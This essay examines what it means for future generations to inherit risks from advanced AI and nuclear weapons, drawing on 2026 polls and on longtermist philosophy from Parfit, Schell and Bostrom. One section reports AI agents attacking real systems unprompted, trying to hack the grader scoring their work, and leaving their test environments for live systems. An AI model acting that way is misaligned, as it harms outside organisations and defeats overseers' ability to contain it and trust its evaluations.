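# Future Generations and the Risks of Advanced AI and Nuclear Weapons

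## How a catastrophic risk can be inherited

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. Artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task does not exist yet, but several companies are trying to build it. Either technology could do worldwide harm, and people who fear them often talk about the world their children and grandchildren will inherit. Some worry about both. In a letter the Los Angeles Times printed in *AI isn’t the only danger to humanity that companies should rein in* (2026), a reader named Laurie Jacobs took little comfort in being saved from AI if environmental collapse and nuclear war were still to come.

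When people say that their grandchildren will inherit these risks, they could mean three different things. Later generations may live under a continuing danger, they may live in a world whose rules somebody fixed before they were born, or there may be no later generations at all. These situations differ most in how much later generations could do about them.

### Three meanings of inheritance

An *inherited risk* is a danger that one generation creates and later generations must live under without having chosen it. Nuclear arsenals are a clear example. In *The responsibility of scientists*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2026) recalls that the project to build the first bombs directly employed more than 130,000 people, who worked in great haste because of a claim that Nazi Germany was close to having its own bomb. The claim was wrong, and Germany surrendered before the American weapons were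 ready. Eighty-one years later, nuclear weapons still exist, and a child born this year had no say in their creation. Later generations can still reduce the danger they inherit. By Rovelli's account, American and Soviet leaders cut their stockpiles by 80 per cent under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, but he complains that Western nations have since turned away from such efforts.

*Lock-in* is a state in which values, institutions or rulers become so stable that later people cannot change them. AI could cause it through *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, described how this might begin in a post that CBS News quotes in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. If companies learn to control such machines,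 the machines would obey "a tiny handful of people", and Kokotajlo thinks power would be more concentrated than at any time in history. If those people used the machines to run the police, the army and the choice of their own successors, a woman born in 2200 would live by rules that she had no part in making and could not change. This could happen even if she were safe and the technology worked as its makers intended. Whether any regime could last that long is an open question.

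Extinction would leave no heirs, so it can be called an inheritance only figuratively. Anita Chabria's Los Angeles Times column *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) opens with the proviso that people will look back on this year only if there are future generations. The stock example of how AI might prevent that is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the Associated Press retells in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. Somebody tells an advanced AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The AI harms people without malice, because they are in the way. The example illustrates a kind of failure and is not a forecast.

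A nuclear arsenal is a continuing danger for as long as nobody fires it, but a large enough nuclear war might leave no one to inherit it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded in a report cited by the Associated Press that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision-making chain, or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

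Distinguishing the meanings is still useful, because resolving one fear may not resolve the others. A proof that no AI could ever kill everyone would not settle whether a few people could use AI to rule for centuries. A treaty that dismantled every warhead would remove the continuing danger only for as long as later governments complied with it.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The hydrogen bomb made the end of humanity a subject for expert testimony, and the debate still uses the terms it acquired then. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on what a nuclear war would do. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* calls it the most celebrated of his many broadcasts and reports that he wanted an authoritative statement of scientific opinion to follow.

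That statement became *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). Eleven people signed it, including Albert Einstein, who died before it was released in London on 9 July 1955. Pugwash, the scientists' movement that grew out of it, still publishes the text. The signatories wrote as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", and asked readers to set aside their feelings about communism and think of themselves in the same way. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in its own piece titled *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, describes the text as a plea to humankind and not to any head of state. That is true of the body, but the closing resolution urges governments to find peaceful means of settling their disputes.

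The Russell–Einstein Manifesto argued that the public misjudged the main danger of nuclear war. People pictured the loss of cities, which the signatories considered one of the minor disasters. If everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, they wrote, the world might recover in a few centuries. They were more worried about fallout. Engineers could now make a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. If it exploded near the ground or under water, it would throw radioactive particles into the upper air, and these would sink back as dust or rain over an area that nobody could yet measure. Such dust had already reached Japanese fishermen and their catch after the test at Bikini. The signatories concluded that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race".

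The Manifesto offered thin evidence. It gave no probability and did not name the authorities behind its figures, and the signatories conceded that no expert would call the worst outcome certain. They argued that nobody could rule it out, and that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest. Warnings about AI now often make the same kind of argument.

The signatories also asked why such a warning fails to move people. They thought that "mankind" was a vague and abstract word, and that readers scarcely imagined the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. They mentioned family to make the danger easier to imagine. They did not claim that anyone owes unborn people a life, and in 1955 their phrase covered both living schoolchildren and people not yet conceived, without distinguishing between them. The war did not come, but the grandchildren of those first readers, now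 adults, inherited the continuing danger.

### Global and existential catastrophe

Later writers introduced two terms for the distinction in the remark about London, New York and Moscow. A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills or gravely harms people on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, was a global catastrophe from which humanity recovered. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

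The second half of that definition includes some futures in which many people are alive. A permanent tyranny would qualify. So might what Bostrom called a "false utopia", in which people get what they asked a superintelligence for but permanently lose something essential to human flourishing. Lock-in need not be a catastrophe, since the values or institutions that become fixed could be decent, but later people would still have lost the power to correct a mistake. An arsenal that nobody has fired poses a risk of catastrophe but is not itself a catastrophe.

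*Intergenerational concern* means caring about how later generations will fare. People express it in public debate, and psychologists can measure how much of it they have with surveys. It differs from a view about what people owe to whom, so someone can feel a great deal of it and have no opinion on whether extinction would wrong people who never come to exist.

### Children and people not yet born

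The phrase "our children and grandchildren" still joins two groups that need separate treatment. In *Parents confront a new fear*, CNN reporter Brittany Shammas (2026) describes how Molly Kinder saw apocalyptic warnings about AI while walking home from dropping her children off at elementary school. Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian retelling of the CNN story, adds that Kinder had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder used to research such matters at the Brookings Institution, but that morning she reacted as a mother whose first task is to keep her children alive.

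In the same story, Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, thought hard about whether to have a child before she had her son, who is now three and a half. Climate change was among her worries. In *Happy Thanksgiving*, a personal newsletter from November 2026, Twyman reads young AI researchers who expect the end, then thinks of "unborn grandchildren" and the family names that one of them might carry.

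*Future generations*, or posterity, are people not yet born. The term excludes children who are already alive, however young, such as Kinder's. Those children have interests today, parents who can speak for them, and lives that a catastrophe would cut short. Twyman's grandchildren, who have not been born, have none of these. Their existence depends on whether Twyman's son or daughter has children, and on whether companies and governments avoid a disaster in the meantime.

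The difference matters most for extinction. If a catastrophe killed everyone next year, a four-year-old would lose the life she was living, which is clearly bad for her. It is much harder to say what a granddaughter loses if she is never conceived. Some philosophers count the missing life as a loss and think such lives make up most of what extinction would destroy. Others hold the *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, which excludes the granddaughter. Arsenals and lock-in raise this puzzle less sharply because in those cases the granddaughter does exist and has to live with what earlier people left her.

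A catastrophe late in this century could harm people alive today as well as future generations, because a child born in 2026 may well be alive in 2100.

### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had breached real systems. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets and that they also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. *Why AI should worry us more than nukes* (Jagannathan, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's Claude models left their testing areas and reached live systems at three outside organisations. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies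 signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Amodei then called for a slower pace, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. By November, Amodei was outlining legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still thought a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable. That month, Meta's chief AI officer,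 Alexander Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving machines. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* records the demands from members of Congress that followed.

These events brought the warnings a far larger audience, but they are weaker as evidence that a catastrophe is near. Amodei grants that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about a more capable swarm with similar faults. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, cited in Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the danger at 10 to 20 per cent but says that any such number is a wild guess. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments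 are science fiction and help the laboratories recruit.

### Five views

People who accept that the dangers are real can still disagree about what they imply for duties to later generations, and five views dominate the argument. Adherents of *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, hold that the greatest loss in an extinction would be the generations never born. Others think that the people alive today, including children, are reason enough to act, whatever one believes about people who may never exist. An older view treats each generation as a trustee that received the world from earlier generations and must keep it fit for later ones. Some people oppose calls to slow AI development, arguing that delay also harms people because the sick and the poor would wait longer for its potential benefits. Some critics object to the whole discussion, arguing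 that talk of future generations diverts attention from the harm that powerful companies and states are doing now.

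## What people say they fear for the next generations

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer think this is likely. When asked about children, people mention prices, jobs and social media more often than AI. These polls rarely separate fear for people alive now from fear for people not yet born, so they are a poor guide to how much people worry about future generations.

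### AI and human survival

The highest figure from the autumn of 2026 comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of a similar question that Public First, a London research firm, asked for the news organisation Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the research firm Ipsos. The lowest figure dates from early summer, when the American magazine The Argument polled registered voters. Jain (2026) discusses their answers in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

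| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults | A high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
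| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The figures range from 27 to 73 per cent, probably mostly because the polls put different statements to respondents. The range is much too wide for sampling error, and timing doesn't explain it either. The Argument polled before the attack on Hugging Face, which might help to explain its low figure, but the ABC poll's figure was almost as low about a month after the industry's September warnings.

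People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. A mother who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can truthfully tell a pollster that it is unlikely and that she is very concerned about it, because her whole family would die. Answers to a question about concern therefore depend on both how likely people think extinction is and how bad they think it would be, and nearly everyone agrees that it would be very bad.

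Politico's respondents rated only the size of the risk, on a scale with several steps. Seventeen per cent called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a report on the same poll by the Russian news agency Interfax, adds that 15 per cent thought the risk very small, 7 per cent saw none and 15 per cent could not say. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. Without the "moderate" answers, that falls to 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who told the ABC pollsters that the risk was high. The two polls roughly agree, and their headlines differ mostly because of the "moderate" answers.

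The figures fall further when the question sets a deadline. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults and found that 9 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a survey named after a warning by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 26 per cent.

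In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The preceding question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more likely to say they were worried, so YouGov ran a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens without it. The new poll listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share who were very or somewhat concerned about AI was again 46 per cent.

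In the new poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming any causes, and only 43 per cent were concerned. A few questions later, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons should also fear extinction, so the first figure ought to be at least as high as the second. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are worried. If so, asking about AI by name may draw out worries that people would not have raised themselves.

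Comparisons over time are more reliable when the same firm repeats a question. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives fell from 45 to 44 per cent. Concern did not clearly divide people along political lines three years ago, but it has begun to. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap on a broader question, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

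Concern about AI is common among both parties' voters, though. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, but 60 per cent of his voters in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity, as did 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent of each group thought it almost certain.

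These answers may be a poor guide to what people will act on. Only 6 per cent of The Argument's voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI off their list. Jain's headline presents this as a sign that they don't care, but in the discussion Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. With only two choices, somebody could also fear extinction and still pick the cost of living, because a politician seems able to do something about that. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, although AI had risen more than any other issue in the previous year.

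Many people also fear what other people will do with AI more than what AI will do on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

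In the ABC poll, extinction ranked well below more familiar dangers. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54 per cent that it would increase economic inequality. Sixty-two per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. In that scenario, humanity survives but depends on machines. This fear has something in common with the fear of lock-in, though people can stop relying too heavily on a chatbot but cannot escape a permanent regime.

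### Worries about children

For *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March. Seventy-nine per cent were concerned about the effects of technology on children's development, while 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Both questions covered technology in general, so many of those worried about children may have been thinking of phones.

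Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, has asked people "Why do you think today's children in America will grow up worse off?" and let them choose as many reasons as they liked. The share choosing new technologies such as AI fell from 40.8 per cent in 2024 to 39.3 per cent in 2025 and 34.3 per cent in 2026, when people chose ten other reasons more often. Inflation led that year with 54.3 per cent, followed by too much time on social media (50.3) and fewer jobs (47.3). The threat of war drew 36.7 per cent, slightly more than new technologies.

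Oddly, AI became a less common answer here while concern about it rose in other polls. The list of reasons offered may explain this. Research!America added "fewer jobs" in 2025, and the share choosing it rose by almost ten points the following year. A father who expects AI to take his daughter's job could choose that reason without also choosing AI. The question also assumes that children will be worse off, so the percentages don't measure how many Americans believe that.

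Parents also worry about money. Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025) reports an October 2025 survey by Capita, an American family policy group, and YouGov. Among parents of children under 12, 44 per cent expected AI to reduce their family's long-term economic security, 19 per cent expected AI to increase it, and 38 per cent expected no meaningful change. Fathers were twice as likely as mothers to be hopeful (26 per cent against 13 per cent). Capita links this gap to women holding more of the clerical and administrative jobs that AI could automate.

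Capita asked parents about family finances, so they had no way to answer that they feared extinction. Many expect AI to make their families poorer, but the survey doesn't show whether that worries them more than a catastrophe would. Molly Kinder, who saw apocalyptic warnings on the way home from her children's school, might well have given the same answer about her family's finances as a parent who had never heard of such warnings.

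Adults in general, not only parents, worry about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, 71 per cent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. A child now in primary school would start work within that period.

### Young and old

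In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Thirty per cent of the younger group also thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause, compared with 13 per cent of the older group. This difference accounts for only part of the gap in concern about AI, because the gap in concern was larger.

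Pew found a different pattern when it asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In June 2026 the oldest group was the most concerned, at 59 per cent. Among adults under 30 the share was 55 per cent, up from 31 per cent in 2021. Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, whereas concern among under-30s has kept rising. Seventy-three per cent of under-30s now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 per cent two years earlier.

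Other surveys show young adults turning against AI. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of under-30s called it bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of people aged 40 and over. Gallup (2026), which polls with Bentley University, found that Americans had become less positive about AI that year, especially young adults. But CBS News found that views did not closely follow age, and Capita found the opposite pattern among parents. More than a quarter of those aged 18 to 33 thought AI would help their family's finances, compared with just under a tenth of those over 45.

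The effect of age therefore depends on the question. An old man may dislike AI in daily life but think little about extinction. A 20-year-old student may fear both. She has an obvious personal reason to, since most of her working life and remaining years would be at stake, so her fear is not evidence that young people care more about future generations.

### Nuclear weapons beside AI

More people were concerned about nuclear weapons than AI on the only list where YouGov included both in 2023. Sixty-six per cent were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and 46 per cent that AI would. The figures were 66 per cent for world war, 53 per cent for a pandemic and 52 per cent for climate change. Seventy per cent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44 per cent for AI.

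On 14–16 August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Fifty-five per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. Both polls came before the events of summer 2026, and fear of AI may have caught up with fear of nuclear war since then. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent does not prove this, because Quinnipiac asked about threats to survival and did not include nuclear weapons for comparison.

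In the 2023 poll, fear of nuclear weapons did not vary with age. A 20-year-old respondent, born more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, was as likely to be concerned as someone who had lived through the Cuban missile crisis. This is only one poll, but it suggests that people can fear a danger without having lived through the period when it was most prominent. Fear of nuclear extinction also hardly varied with use of AI tools. Among people who often used them, 70 per cent feared it, compared with 69 per cent of people who never did. For extinction by AI, the shares were 63 and 37 per cent.

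The Elders' *Existential threats* reports a survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, commissioned the survey in August 2024. Sixty per cent of respondents saw AI as a significant threat, and 58 per cent saw nuclear weapons as a source of insecurity.

These figures don't show that the two fears were equally strong, because someone who believes that nuclear weapons deter attack might deny that they are a source of insecurity and still dread a nuclear war. Support for disarmament was higher than either figure, at 69 per cent overall and 62 per cent in the United States. Among the AI threats, respondents again agreed most on practical ones, with 81 per cent worried about job losses from automation and 80 per cent about cyberattacks. But 29 per cent said they knew little or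 nothing about the risks of AI.

### Support for slowing AI

Far more Americans want to slow AI than want to abandon it. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent thought AI was already good enough and favoured a pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent preferred to continue for the benefits. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults in the four days to 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55 per cent of them called slowing down a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing.

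CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, which seems to conflict with the 30 per cent who supported a halt in Quinnipiac's poll. But Quinnipiac's option was a halt until the systems were safe, and a person could support that while looking forward to the medical discoveries that would follow.

Many people supported a pause on AI development before the alarms of 2026. In April 2023, after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, YouGov asked three randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about the proposal. One version contained no arguments, and 57 per cent supported the pause. Another quoted the leaders' fears, and 61 per cent supported it. The third added the critics' reply that a pause would threaten large economic and social benefits, and support was still 60 per cent, so the arguments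 on either side made little difference. YouGov's much larger poll earlier that month had found 69 per cent in favour, so support may have fallen slightly within weeks of the letter.

People who want to slow AI development do not necessarily accept that their country could fall behind. Most Americans in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. When Reuters and Ipsos asked respondents to choose, 73 per cent put safe and responsible development ahead of staying in front of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent preferred staying in front. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

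Distrust of the companies may be part of the reason. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought the leaders' warnings that AI could kill humanity were sincere, while 26 per cent thought they were marketing.

Other surveys collected by The Elders suggest some similar feeling abroad. In these, 68 per cent of French respondents and 79 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause, and 55 per cent of people aged 30 and under in Taiwan supported a government-imposed moratorium. The Elders' summary omits the wording of the questions, so the national figures may not be comparable.

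### How far ahead people are thinking

A woman who says she is afraid for human survival may be thinking of herself, her son or people born in 2300. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto's appeal to children and grandchildren was ambiguous in the same way, and "humanity" in a modern survey question is even vaguer. Politico's respondents judged whether AI could "destroy humanity" at some point, so someone who expected that in 2035 and someone who expected it in 2500 could both have called the risk significant.

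Survey questions that specify a time frame usually cover a period within the lifetime of people already born. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey, 40 per cent of respondents expected AI's effect on society over the next twenty years to be negative and 16 per cent expected it to be positive. A four-year-old today will be 24 when that period ends. Some of the people affected will be born during those twenty years, but the answers don't show whether respondents considered them.

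YouGov looked much further ahead in its 2023 poll, asking whether humanity was likely to end within ten, 100, 1,000 or one million years. Eighteen per cent thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51 per cent within a millennium. The difference, roughly a third of respondents, apparently expected a danger that would fall mainly on people not yet born. But YouGov gave no date when it asked how concerned people were, and someone may think humanity will probably be gone by 2900 without worrying about it.

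Measuring concern for future generations requires asking people how much they would mind a catastrophe. Psychologists' experiments on how people judge extinction come closer to this than these polls do. A pollster could also ask the same people how concerned they would be about a catastrophe in 2050 and about an equally deadly one in 2250. If concern fell steeply between the two dates, the fear that people now express for humanity would mostly be fear for themselves and the children they know.

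## The view that the greatest loss would be the generations never born

Longtermists think that a life matters as much in one century as in another, so they consider it a mistake to dread a catastrophe in 2050 but hardly mind an equally deadly one in 2250. They also think that most of the lives at stake in human extinction have not yet begun. Writers developed this argument about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and philosophers later applied it to AI.

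### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is the greater loss. He thought the step from 99 per cent to everyone was "very much greater", but he expected most people to choose the step from peace to the first war.

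Parfit's claim depends on counting future generations as well as deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the first step would kill about 7.9 billion and the second another 80 million, so by deaths alone the first would be far worse. But those 80 million are the people who could rebuild. Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that billion years were a day, civilisation so far would have taken up about half a second. The survivors of the smaller war might have descendants for the rest of the Earth's habitable time, and the larger war would prevent all those lives. This depends on the survivors recovering. If they died out within a few generations, the two wars would differ by only those few generations.

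Parfit thought that two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would object to the vast loss of possible happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would object that the highest achievements were still to come. Parfit's favourite example was non-religious ethics, his own subject. He thought it could progress more than any other because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

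The second reason matters for the objections below because a person can accept it without believing that every additional happy life makes the world better. She might think a planet of ten billion people is no better than a planet of one billion, and still think it would be terrible if nobody ever finished what earlier people had begun.

### Schell's second death

Two years before Parfit's book, the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that human extinction through nuclear war would involve two losses, the deaths of everyone alive and the cancellation of all future generations. He thought blast and radiation were very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but a war might leave the natural world unfit for human survival. Schell called the loss of future generations a "second death", and thought people overlooked it because the first death was already too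 large to take in.

"Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth," Jonathan Schell wrote. To separate the two losses, he imagined a substance that sterilised everyone but did no other harm. Nobody would die early, but the population would slowly shrink until no one was left.

Schell saw the difficulty in this. He asked who the victim would be if cancelling the unborn were a crime, and he declined to picture unborn people waiting to enter life. He located the loss in what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called the "common world", the institutions, cities, art and science that people enter at birth and leave at death. That world survives each person's death, but extinction would end it. He also refused to rate humanity's worth. People apply standards of usefulness, justice and beauty to things, and he thought it made no sense to apply them to the existence of people as such. This put him further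 from the utilitarians than his conclusion might suggest.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) brought future generations into the argument over nuclear deterrence. People at the time asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning whether Soviet rule would be worse than dying in a nuclear war. McMahan thought this comparison too narrow, perhaps above all because it left out a nuclear war's effect on later generations. A people under Soviet rule could have free descendants. Schell made a similar point when he wrote that any political system can change and decline but extinction is eternal. If AI made it possible to lock in a political system permanently, it might no longer be true that any system can change.

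### From nuclear war to AI

The same argument applies to deaths caused by AI. A superintelligence acting to remove humans as an obstacle might also be less likely than a nuclear war to leave survivors, which would make Parfit's second step, from 99 per cent dead to 100 per cent, the one to worry about.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the concern beyond extinction to anything that threatens humanity's entire future. He argued that on many theories of value even a small reduction in such risks has enormous expected value, and proposed a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), judged AI the largest of this century's existential risks. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), put more weight on lock-in, which could leave future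 generations alive but much worse off. Longtermists therefore care about both whether humanity has a future and how good that future is.

### The argument in numbers

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a trillion people could still live if humanity avoids extinction, which would take less than 8,000 years at the present rate of about 130 million births a year. Suppose also that a safety project would lower the chance of extinction from AI from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent. The project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, so in expectation it saves a millionth of a trillion lives, or one million.

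If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the same calculation gives a millionth of that number, or 8,000. Counting future generations therefore makes the project 125 times as valuable, but it would still be worth a good deal even if we left them out.

Bostrom used far larger numbers. David Thorstad quotes Bostrom's estimate in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*: an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10 quadrillion lives, even if humanity never settled space and no minds ever ran on computers. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Almost nothing a charity or government does for people today could do as much good, and sums like this lead some philosophers to strong longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be the first priority in our most important choices.

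The argument has six premises:

1. A life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
2. It is good for people with good lives to come into existence, so their absence is a loss.
3. Most future lives would be good, or good enough to outweigh the bad ones.
4. Humanity would have a long and populous future if it avoided this particular catastrophe.
5. Somebody can find an action that lowers the risk without raising another risk by as much.
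6. People should rank actions by expected value, however small the probabilities.

The fourth and fifth premises are mostly claims about how the world works. Thorstad thinks longtermists' estimates are too high, partly because a danger that persists for centuries would shorten the future they hope to save. The fifth premise deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the same multiplication applies to increases in risk. If a well-meant project started a race between companies and raised the risk by one in a million, the expected loss would be a million lives. The person-affecting view denies the second premise.

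### Whether anyone loses by never existing

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, the philosopher Melinda Roberts (2025) considers the third child she could have had but never did. Few people would say that she wronged this child, since no one exists who is disappointed or whose life would have gone better. A person-affecting theorist applies the same reasoning to extinction, which harms the people it kills but not the generations who would have followed. On this view, Schell's sterilising substance would be bad only for the living, who would grow old in an emptying world.

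Common sense largely supports the objection. If a happy life never being lived were the same kind of loss as a death, every couple who stopped at two children would have caused something comparable to a fatal accident, a conclusion few longtermists want to accept.

Defenders of this view can reply that a loss does not always create a duty to prevent it. Having a child takes years of a parent's life, and parents may refuse that burden even if the child would have been happy. A government that risks extinction has no comparable excuse. This reply clears parents of blame, but it does not show that the absence of a third child is a loss, which person-affecting theorists deny.

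Parfit answered more directly. He argued that morality needs a principle about the quality and quantity of lives that doesn't depend on whether an act is good or bad for particular people. One of his reasons was that our choices also affect who is born, which is a problem for every theory of duties to later generations. If he is right, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no one.

But the simplest principle of this kind, which ranks outcomes by total happiness, leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the conclusion that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, because its total happiness is greater. Parfit could not accept this. He hoped someone would find a theory that avoided it, which he called Theory X, but admitted that he had "so far failed" to do so. Longtermists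 who multiply probabilities by trillions of lives often rely on the principle Parfit rejected, although his claim about the three outcomes does not require it.

A person-affecting theorist could still object to Parfit's second group that an unwritten symphony also harms nobody. But many people would regret the loss of a language even if its last speakers died content, so it is odd to think that nothing can be bad unless it harms an identifiable person. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and a reader who thinks the third child's absence is no loss has a respectable reason to reject the second premise.

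### Happy lives and miserable lives

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony, but that nobody has a duty to have a child just because the child would be happy. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. It seems harmless in family life, but it has surprising effects on calculations of the value of humanity's future.

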